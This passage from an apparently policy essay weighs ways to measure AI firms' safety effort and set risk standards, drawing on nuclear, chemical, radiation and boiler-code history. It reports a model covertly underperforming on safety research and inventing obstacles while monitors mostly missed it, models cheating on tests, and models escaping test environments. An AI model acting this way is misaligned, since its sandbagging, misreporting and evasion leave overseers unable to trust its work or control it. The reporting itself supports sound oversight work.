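| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The winter scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Small changes in score between the two editions mean little, partly because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. OpenAI's grade, for example, dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss in this way.

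The Index mostly grades what companies do and disclose rather than how much effort they put in. Only two indicators come close to measuring effort, one on the safety research a company publishes and one on its support for outside researchers. The institute also asked each company to list its technical safety teams and their sizes, separate product safety from longer-term research, and count every person once. This is about as good a question as a society could write. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI named eight areas of work and Anthropic named four teams, but neither said how many people worked in them.

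The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It is also an advocacy group, and companies earn credit on one of the 37 indicators for answering the institute's own survey and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. A professional society might look more neutral, but it would have the same trouble verifying what companies report.

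The institute hopes visible grades will put reputational pressure on companies to improve, but there is little sign of that so far. The three leaders' grades have barely changed, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Those three leaders and one other company have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to weaken before governments had a replacement ready. Meta did improve after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but new laws in Europe and the United States also required such frameworks.

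### When AI does the research

All of these measures depend on the assumption that an hour or a dollar spent on safety produces roughly as much work as one spent elsewhere. OpenAI found in November 2026 that this can be false when an AI system does the work. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI's staff had noticed its GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as capabilities research or as safety research. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10 percent under the safety description, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse.

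Suppose that a company gives 30 percent of its AI agents' time to safety and the rest to capabilities, and that these completion rates (10 percent for safety and 16 percent for capabilities) hold for all its work. For every 100 units of time, safety gets 30 × 0.10 = 3 units of finished work and capabilities get 70 × 0.16 = 11.2. The company would report a safety share of 30 percent, but safety would make up only 21 percent of its finished work.

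An auditor couldn't apply a standard correction, because the gap varies between models. OpenAI found almost no gap in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during training for reasons OpenAI did not fully identify, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. An honest company could therefore report a figure for safety effort that was badly wrong.

The model's behaviour was linked to ethical doubts about its tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. That makes the motive look less sinister, but it doesn't make effort easier to measure, because a refusal would have appeared in the records and the half-hearted work did not.

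Automation also makes the older measures less reliable. Headcount is a poor measure of safety effort at a company where AI agents do most of the research, and so is the number of safety papers, since agents can write them in any quantity. Computing power is a better measure because agents need chips whatever they work on, but it still measures what goes into the research rather than what the research achieves.

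The alternative is to measure how models behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 percent of cases, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 percent. Yet two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. A company can rank near the top on one test and near the bottom on another, so a society that reduced these results to a single grade would lose most of the information. Tests of behaviour also cover only the models that companies make available, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models under internal testing.

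### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Outsiders can only count what they can see. The American nuclear industry let insiders look instead. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members are companies, so it is not a professional society, but much of its work is peer inspection, the assessment of a plant by experts from similar plants. It goes roughly like this:

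1. INPO's staff study a plant's performance data and its reports of past mishaps.
2. About every two years, a team of some twenty specialists spends two weeks at the plant. Several are on loan from other operators. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and interview workers.
3. The team presents its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. The company replies with a plan to fix the problems, and the next team checks whether it did.
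4. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grade.
5. At a yearly meeting, INPO shows the chief executives how all the plants compare, by name. Those with good plants get congratulations from their peers, and those with bad ones have to sit through it.
6. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to plants, requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

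The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business. The law also gives them a financial stake in each other's safety, because every reactor owner in the country has to contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance.

American nuclear plants became much safer. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the 2000s. An automatic shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong, so the number of shutdowns is a reasonable indicator of safety, though not a direct measure of the risk of a meltdown. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from under 60 percent of their maximum to about 90 percent.

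It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and plants earn more money when they run without interruption.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania gives a better idea of what peer pressure could do by itself. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner, whose two top executives left within months. The letter probably mattered, but only after the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

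Inspectors can also miss things. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid over several years. INPO's teams visited during that time, but workers didn't find the damage until 2002.

Operators copied the system internationally in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It reviews plants in dozens of countries, including Russia and China, so peer inspection is possible even between hostile countries. But no single regulator or insurer backs it. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant was a member when a tsunami wrecked three of the plant's reactors in 2011. Until then, the association had focused on how staff ran a plant and much less on whether its design could survive such an event. It has since widened its reviews and made them more frequent.

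### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a gentler version called Responsible Care. Canadian producers started it in 1985, soon after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. At the end of the 1980s the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealings with their neighbours. For the first decade or so they largely assessed themselves, and the association had no explicit penalty for companies that fell short.

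King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions each plant reported to the government by how poisonous each substance was, adjusted for the plant's size and type of business, and compared members of the programme with non-members.

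Firms that joined tended to be already more polluting than comparable firms. Emissions fell across the industry, so the association could point to its members' progress, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

A later study with better controls for who joins found something similar. Using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But their companion paper found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent.

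Companies' incentives help reconcile these results. An explosion is expensive and public, so a company has its own reasons to follow good advice on preventing one. Ordinary pollution mainly harms other people, who may never learn where it came from. Responsible Care seems to have worked where members already wanted the result and failed where they had to give something up.

### The White House accord

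On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies that train frontier models to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor to assess it, and send all the reports to a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

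Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

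| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO's staff and experts from other operators | Mostly the company itself | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| Who learns the result | Every operator's chief executive, and the insurer | The trade association | The company's own board committee |
| Cost of a bad result | Embarrassment, higher premiums, pressure on the board | None stated | None stated |

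The accord is stronger than early Responsible Care because it has an external auditor. But the consequences of a bad report are much closer to those under Responsible Care than to those under INPO, because the board that receives the report can keep it from rivals, insurers and customers.

The White House's SI Force ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI) has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Two of the bills in Congress that they describe would go further and rely on independent organisations to verify companies' safety. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that self-regulation of this kind is equivalent to no regulation and calls for compulsory licensing of companies instead. The claim about self-regulation is too broad, given the record on chemical accidents, but the writer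 is right that nothing in the accord would stop a company from ignoring it.

If the chemical industry is a guide, the accord will do the most about failures that embarrass the companies, such as models that break into other firms' systems, and the least about slow harms that nobody can trace to one developer. Its members also have less reason to help one another than nuclear operators did. In 1979 most American power companies had a monopoly in their own region, so sharing a good safety practice didn't lose them customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident may bring them business as well as tighter rules.

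Some of what made INPO work could be copied. The companies could use their regular meetings to compare audit results, with each company named, and an insurer could ask to see the results before setting a premium. Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a self-regulatory body under a government agency, modelled on the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency would serve as the background regulator that INPO had and the accord lacks.

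### Could a society get the data?

INPO can inspect a plant because the plant's owner is a member and has agreed to inspections. A society of individual engineers and researchers would have no such agreement with companies. It could ask them for information, as the Future of Life Institute does, but they may be becoming less likely to provide it. The average score for company transparency in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025, with particular gaps in disclosure about computing power.

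Some companies have recently become more open in other ways. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published how well its base models predict text over time and will allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Neither step reveals how much OpenAI spends on safety, though an embedded evaluator could learn a good deal about that spending.

Publicly traded companies have to disclose more. Anthropic is preparing to go public, and has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, according to the same Common Dreams article. Such companies' filings may give a society the total to compare safety spending with, but are unlikely to include the safety spending itself, because accounting rules don't require it.

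The society's members would know a lot that their employers don't publish, such as the size of their own teams. However, most will have signed confidentiality agreements, and the reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. An anonymous survey would protect members better, but its results would be skewed if safety staff were more likely to join the society. Suppose a company has 3,000 technical staff, of whom 300 work on safety. If 20 percent of the safety staff join and only 2 percent of the others do, the society will have 60 members who work on safety and 54 who don't. A survey of these members would put the company's safety share at 53 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent. The society could still track changes over time if the mix of people who join stays about the same.

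Promising secrecy would persuade some AI companies to share information. INPO used to give its reports on mishaps to the nuclear regulator in confidence, and when campaigners sued to see them, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could keep them secret. Operators would probably have reported less if the campaigners had won. But a society that promised AI companies secrecy would have nothing to publish, and publicity is its only way to put pressure on them unless an insurer or a regulator can act on private results.

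A society could do much of this monitoring without access to private information, because conference papers and most government actions are public. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A society could carry out a similar assessment every year and also count papers to identify neglected research topics.

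The society could probably best help measure companies' own safety effort by writing the definitions and letting someone else collect the numbers. If a respected body had agreed on a few standard headings, the auditors whom companies must hire by the end of December could use them to ask each company about its safety staff and computing power. Maintaining the headings would take few people, which matters because the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI had a staff of three in the 2025 headcount.

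## Standards for risk analysis

Standard categories for reporting safety staff and spending would show how hard a company is trying, but not whether its next model is safe enough to release. Engineers answer that kind of question with risk analysis. They identify what can go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it is, and compare the result with a stated limit. When each company picks its own method and limit, outsiders can't compare the results. A company in a hurry can also pick whichever method and limit let it go ahead, which a common standard makes harder.

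### What a risk standard fixes

A complete standard settles five questions. The right-hand column gives the answers for radiation workers, whose field has one of the oldest risk standards.

| Part of the standard | Question it settles | Answer for radiation workers |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Which harms must the analysis cover? | Mainly fatal cancer from routine exposure |
| Method of estimation | How does an analyst get from measurements to a risk? | Multiply the dose by a risk per unit of dose |
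| Evidence | Which data count? | Each worker's dose records, and cancer deaths among people with known doses |
| Limit | How much risk is acceptable? | About 1 death per 1,000 workers a year |
| Signature | Who answers for the result? | The employer |

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, worked through these questions in 1990, when it revised its radiation dose limit for workers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011) sets out the reasoning and the arithmetic. The arithmetic uses the sievert, a unit of dose that accounts for how much harm each type of radiation does to the body.

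1. The hazard is a fatal cancer, which may appear decades after the exposure.
2. A worker receives 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year from age 18 to 65. Over 47 years that comes to 940 mSv, or 0.94 sieverts.
3. The ICRP estimated the risk of fatal cancer for workers at 4 percent per sievert. The worker's lifetime risk is therefore 0.94 × 4, or nearly 4 percent.
4. The ICRP set the highest tolerable risk of death from work at 1 in 1,000 a year. Over 47 years that adds up to 4.7 percent.
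5. The worker's risk is below the ceiling, so the dose is tolerable. At 50 mSv a year the risk would be 9.4 percent, twice the ceiling.

The fourth step is the value judgement, which no experiment could settle. The ICRP thought that a yearly risk of 1 in 100 was clearly unacceptable and that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that workers ordinarily accept, provided they know of the risk, gain something from the job and have an employer who has done everything reasonable to reduce it. By this arithmetic, a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would allow 25 mSv a year and a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 only 2.5 mSv, even though the science is the same.

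The other steps involve smaller judgements. The ICRP could have compared the worker's annual risk, rather than lifetime risk, with 1 in 1,000. A worker who receives 20 mSv a year passes that level in their early sixties, because radiation mostly causes cancers in old age. The choice therefore depends on whether a death at 75 matters as much as one at 45. Adding an allowance for non-fatal cancers and hereditary damage brings the lifetime figure to about 5 percent, which is slightly above the ceiling, but the ICRP accepted it as close enough.

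Experts have a special claim to be heard on the risk per sievert of radiation, but not on how many deaths are tolerable, because the people who bear the risk know at least as much about what they are willing to accept. A safety society could propose a limit for AI, but it would need authority from something other than its members' technical knowledge.

### From X-ray burns to national law

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) reports that experimenters suffered burns within a year and skin cancers within about four years. In 1936 the German Röntgen Society put up a monument naming 169 people who had died from their work with radiation. By 1959 the list had grown to 360 names from 22 countries.

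Professional societies were slow to act on X-ray safety and at first had little effect. The Röntgen Society in Britain recommended codes of practice in 1915, when the war had brought in many new X-ray operators, but few people seem to have paid attention. The American Roentgen Ray Society set up a protection committee in 1920. A group of British scientists formed their own in 1921 and published recommendations first. In 1928 the second International Congress of Radiology, in Stockholm, adopted the British recommendations with minor changes. The congress also created the committee that is now the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP).

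Those early recommendations set no dose limit. The British committee specified how much lead should surround an X-ray tube and told operators to work no more than seven hours a day and spend their time off outdoors. A numerical limit needed an agreed unit of dose, which radiologists adopted only in 1928. The first international limit followed in 1934.

| Date | Limit for workers, in mSv a year | Main reason |
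|---|---|---|
| 1934 | About 500 | To prevent burns, anaemia and other visible injuries |
| 1950 | About 150 | Concern about leukaemia and other delayed harm |
| Late 1950s | 50 | Concern about genetic damage and cancer |
| 1977 | 50 | First numerical estimate of the cancer risk |
| 1990 | 20 on average over five years, and never more than 50 | Higher estimates of the cancer risk |

The ICRP's 1977 dose limit looked safe because the ICRP chose to compare average risks. The commission estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 1 percent per sievert and noted that where the annual limit of 50 mSv applied, workers received about 5 mSv a year on average. Their average risk was therefore about 1 in 20,000 a year, which compared well with that in industries known for safety, where fewer than 1 worker in 10,000 died in accidents each year. But a worker at the limit faced an annual risk of 1 in 2,000,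 ten times the average.

During the 1980s, survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan developed more tumours than earlier estimates had implied. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) at first resisted calls for lower limits, arguing that good practice already kept doses far below them. In 1990 its drafting group proposed a flat limit of 20 mSv a year, and the commission's 12 members split six to six. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the proposal but would not use his casting vote to break the tie, so the commission compromised by averaging the limit over five years. The most influential limit in radiation safety therefore came partly from a tied vote, even though the ICRP had better data than almost any other body that sets safety limits.

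The ICRP can't make anyone follow its advice, but European governments wrote it into law. The European Community based a 1980 directive on the 1977 recommendations, and Britain implemented that directive in regulations in 1985. The 1990 recommendations led to a new directive in 1996 and new British regulations in 1999. By then, most British workers were already well below the new limit. One reason was a 1985 rule that required employers to investigate whenever a worker's dose reached 15 mSv in a year. Many employers came to treat 15 mSv as the limit, although the regulator had not intended that.

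The United States never adopted the 1990 recommendations. It had just finished a long revision of its own rules and did not want to start again, so its limit for workers is still 50 mSv. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to keep its dose limits but replace the principle that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", according to an NRC press release (2026). President Trump had earlier ordered the agency to reconsider the scientific model behind the rule, in which every extra dose adds some risk, however small. The agency kept the model and declined to name any dose as safe because the evidence did not support one, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

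The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the old principle to a road sign that tells drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable below the speed limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that without it companies would lose their incentive to maintain practices that protect workers. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes both. They disagree about policy rather than radiation's effects on the body. The ICRP has given governments a common way to estimate the risk, but they still differ on how much of it to accept.

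### Did the limits protect radiologists?

The best evidence comes from a British study, *100 years of observation on British radiologists* (Berrington and colleagues, 2001), of radiologists and radiotherapists who had registered with a radiological society between 1897 and 1979. The researchers followed them until 1 January 1997 and compared their deaths with those of doctors in general. *Mortality of British Radiologists* (Doll, 2005) reports that the study included 2,698 men and that the researchers lost track of only 27. By 1997, 1,198 had died, 228 of them from cancer.

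The main measure is the standardised mortality ratio, the number of radiologists who died divided by the number who would have died at the same rate as other doctors of their age. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Ratio for cancer deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All who registered after 1920 | 1.04 | 0.89 to 1.21 |
| Those of them registered for more than 40 years | 1.41 | 1.03 to 1.90 |

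Overall, radiologists who registered after the first recommendations thus died of cancer about as often as other doctors, but their risk varied with when they entered the profession. It was higher than other doctors' for men who entered in 1921–34 and 1935–54, and lower for men who entered after 1954. The risk also rose with time since registration, and after 40 years the excess was 41 percent. Berrington and colleagues think this excess was probably a late effect of radiation on those who had registered before 1955.

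The pattern is what one would expect if successive limits made the work safer, but the study can't prove that they did.

Nobody measured the early radiologists' doses, and the groups correspond only roughly to periods with different limits. Equipment and shielding also improved over the same decades, so a radiologist in 1960 might have received less radiation than one in 1930 even if no committee had set limits.

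Smoking also complicates the comparison. Doll reports that radiologists had smoked less than other doctors since 1951. The early groups had fewer cancer deaths than their probable doses would predict, but only because they had fewer of the cancers that smoking causes. Their death rate from other cancers was higher than other doctors'. Some of the apparent success of radiation protection may therefore have come from radiologists smoking less.

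The most recent group was also still fairly young. A man who registered at 30 in 1979 was only 48 when the study ended, and the excess in earlier groups was clearest after 40 years. The lack of an excess among these men is encouraging, but a longer follow-up would be more convincing.

There was also no comparison group of radiologists who worked without recommendations. Studies from other countries help a little. Among American radiologists, those who started in 1920–39 had notably more deaths from leukaemia and lymphoma, according to the review *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists*. This supports the view that early radiologists received too much radiation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the limits from that of better machines.

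The study is stronger evidence that the early limits were too lax, because men who worked under them still had an excess of cancer decades later. Doll recalls that between 1928 and 1945 experts generally believed they knew how to use radiation without harming the operator. Doubts arose in 1944, when a researcher named March checked the membership list of the American Roentgen Ray Society against death notices in medical journals. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57 percent of the radiologists' deaths and 0.44 percent of other doctors' deaths.

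Both March and the British researchers found their subjects through professional societies' records. Without those records, it would have been much harder to discover that the limits were wrong.

### The boiler code

In the first decade of the twentieth century, insurers recorded roughly 400 to 550 boiler explosions a year in the United States, and usually between 200 and 400 deaths. In March 1905, a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts created a board in 1907 to write boiler rules, and Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911. Other states and cities wrote different ones, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next.

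The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a single boiler code. It published the code in an edition dated 1914 and formally adopted it in 1915. The code specified materials, joints, safety valves and tests, and gave formulas for calculating how much pressure a boiler could stand. It required a safety factor of five, meaning that a boiler's calculated bursting pressure had to be at least five times its working pressure.

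Unlike the ICRP, the committee never had to say how many deaths were acceptable, because it chose a large margin to cover whatever the engineers didn't know. As steel and methods of calculation improved, later editions lowered the safety factor to 4 and then, in 1999, to 3.5. An early standard with a wide enough margin does not have to become stricter over time.

The boiler code became law much as O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe for American safety standards in general. Experts in an industry converge on good practice, a private organisation uses a formal process to write it down precisely, and legislators then refer to that text in law. Manufacturers helped persuade states to adopt the boiler code because they wanted one set of rules. In 1919 state officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that a boiler that passed inspection in one state could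 be used in another. By 1982, 46 states and all but one Canadian province had adopted the code.

Insurers gave owners a second reason to comply. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had inspected the boilers it insured since 1866, and inspectors from such companies later began checking boilers against the code during manufacture. Both the boiler maker and an independent inspector must sign the data report. The independent inspector's signature is the part of the boiler system that voluntary AI standards most obviously lack.

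The later record is very good. Between 1992 and 2001 the National Board counted 127 deaths from boiler and pressure vessel accidents, or about 13 a year, when the country had roughly three times its 1910 population. It attributed more than four-fifths of the accidents to human error or ignorance, such as poor maintenance or letting a boiler run low on water. One would expect this pattern if the code had largely dealt with weak boilers.

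The code was only one cause of the decline. Electric motors replaced many of the steam engines in factories, welded joints replaced riveted ones, and insurers had been inspecting boilers for almost fifty years before the code existed. Comparing explosion rates in states that adopted the code early and late would test its effect better than the national trend does. Still, the link from the code to safety is unusually direct, because a boiler that can withstand five times its working pressure is less likely to burst. Few rules for AI developers are as clearly connected to the harm they are meant to prevent.

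### How a competitor used the code

Once buyers and governments rely on a code, whoever interprets it has power over the companies that must comply. ASME learned this from a dispute over a small safety device.

A low-water cutoff stops the fuel supply when a boiler has too little water. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won one of its important customers with a cutoff that included a time delay. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee on heating boilers. He and other McDonnell & Miller executives met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin of Hartford Steam Boiler, and together they planned an inquiry to ASME about whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the code.

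ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as the procedure required, and he prepared the reply. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, suggested that a time delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote in 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers remained wary.

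Hydrolevel sued all three organisations. McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME fought the case to the Supreme Court and lost 6–3 in 1982. It argued that it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. The Court held it liable anyway, because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The Court described ASME as "in reality an extra-governmental agency" and reasoned that a society that had to pay for such abuses would take more care to prevent them.

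ASME then required at least five people to review each interpretation, began publishing all its interpretations and made its volunteers sign conflict-of-interest statements. Congress has since given organisations that write standards in good faith some protection under antitrust law. O'Keefe and colleagues count this protection as an advantage of using standards for cooperation on safety between AI companies.

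An AI society would face the same danger, since the people who know most about frontier models mostly work for a few competing companies. A committee of their employees might have to decide whether a company that publishes its model for anyone to download could ever meet a standard for containing dangerous models. A "no" might be correct, but it would also shut out some of their employers' cheapest competitors. The society would need rules like ASME's before it issued its first interpretation, and it should require members with a stake in the answer to recuse themselves.

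### How current AI standards handle risk

Several organisations have published standards or guidance for AI risk. They mostly specify how a company should organise its analysis and leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Instrument | How it handles estimation | Who sets the limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | The organisation chooses a method and documents it | The organisation | For 42001, a certifier may audit the management process |
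| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | It suggests topics and methods of measurement | The user of the framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company must analyse four named risks and test its model | The company, which must justify its choice | The EU's AI Office |
| Government AI institutes | They run their own tests of dangerous capabilities | Nobody; the institutes report what they find | The institute, often with the company's consent |

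ISO and IEC are international organisations that write standards through committees of national delegations. Their 2023 guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts a general risk management standard. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

The framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, also dates from 2023 and explicitly does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Under either approach, one company could accept a 1-in-100 yearly chance that its model enables a serious cyberattack, another could accept at most 1 in 10,000, and both could fully comply with the guidance.

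The EU code of 2025 comes closest to a full risk standard, though each company still decides how much risk to accept. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires every signatory to analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company must define levels of risk in measurable terms, say which ones it will accept, leave a safety margin and report its reasoning to the AI Office. It may express its estimate in numbers or words. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the EU's AI Act.

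The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart contribute evidence by testing models, sometimes before release, but neither has set a level of risk above which a company must stop. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that such institutes are well placed to help write standards because they combine technical expertise with the credibility of a government body.

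A more concrete example is *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI. It covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Testers send a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a group of specialised language models judges the replies, and people check a small sample of those judgements. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. An open working group, mostly researchers and engineers, made the design decisions by consensus, much as a professional society might.

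The benchmark specifies the hazards, the method and the evidence, which is more than the official frameworks do. But the first version tested only one prompt and one reply at a time, in English, so it could not detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. It was also not designed for the failures of 2026, in which models acting on their own broke out of test environments. Ghosh and colleagues themselves warn that no such test can guarantee safety. Most of the benchmark's grades also depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system, so a "Good" reflects what other chatbots achieve rather than how much harm is tolerable.

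### Is AI ready for a common standard?

The main difficulty is estimating how often failures will occur. Testers can count frequent failures, such as a chatbot giving harmful advice, but rare failures require many more tests. If a model completes 1,000 independent trials without trying to escape, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that it would try in fewer than about 3 trials in 1,000. When no failures occur, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so a company would need about 300,000 trials without an escape attempt to support a limit of 1 in 100,000.

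Computers can run that many trials, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks described as safety research suggests that the second assumption can easily fail. Each new model also needs new trials, whereas radiation affects the body the same way today as it did in 1934. If a catastrophe has never happened, there are no cases to count, so an analyst has to imagine the steps that would lead to it and estimate the probability of each. Two competent analysts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred.

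Fort suggests judging each kind of standard by whether the science behind it is mature enough. In 2024 NIST considered terminology, shared testing practices and incident response plans ready for standardisation, but thought that methods for explaining a model's decisions needed more basic research. Because limits depend on values, Fort assigns safety thresholds to a group of like-minded countries, and incident response plans to cooperation between the United States and China. In an international society, Chinese and American members could probably agree on how to report an escape long before they agreed on what probability of escape is acceptable.

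There are serious reasons to wait before setting a standard. A standard that adopts a bad method makes everyone use it, and developers then train their models to pass the test rather than to be safe. Courts and customers may treat a pass as proof that the company took enough care. O'Keefe and colleagues support standards for advanced AI but say the drawbacks include slow procedures, a preference for uniformity over experimentation, and the risk that industry employees capture the process. According to Fort, ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. On the typical schedule, an AI standard published in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would not be revised until 2026.

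Supporters of early standards can reply that radiation limits also began as rough guesses. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated the doses that operators received in a few well-run X-ray departments, where the staff seemed healthy. He proposed a monthly limit of one hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin. The 1934 limit was close to his figure. It was about 25 times the limit on average dose that the ICRP recommends today, and it did not account for cancer. Even so, it gave employers a figure to compare doses against, and the ICRP could tighten it as evidence arrived.

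The history supports this reply only in part. The early limit probably reduced exposure, but it also reassured people who were still in danger, and some of them died of cancer decades later. The system recovered because researchers kept checking the limit against what happened to radiologists, and because the ICRP was willing to change it. Radiation also harmed people one at a time, so a mistaken limit left most of them alive and produced evidence for the next one. If the worst fears about AI are right, there might be no chance to correct a mistaken limit. That is a stronger argument for wide safety margins, like the boiler code's, than for having no standard while companies keep releasing models.

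A society could begin as the radiologists did, with precautions instead of a numerical limit. Examples include the containment rules that scientists called for in October 2026 and anaesthetists' standards for monitoring patients. The society could also specify that a company should record the hazards it considered, its estimate for each before release, the tests behind the estimate and the name of the person who approved it. Researchers could then compare any incidents with the estimates to find out which methods worked, much as they used the radiological societies' membership lists to study death rates among radiologists.

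O'Keefe and colleagues want any new standards organisation for advanced AI to update its standards very quickly, publish them free of charge and state how much risk each one removes. A society could go further and give every standard an expiry date, perhaps a year after publication, so that outdated methods would lapse unless members voted to keep them. Legislators who refer to a standard would then have to plan for its replacement.

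Even a good standard might have little effect on the most advanced companies. Peter Cihon, who wrote an early report on standards for AI governance, said in a comment on the article by O'Keefe and colleagues that standards rarely influence the leaders in a field and usually spread the leaders' practices to everyone else. Spreading those practices would still be useful in an industry where five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index got a D- or an F.

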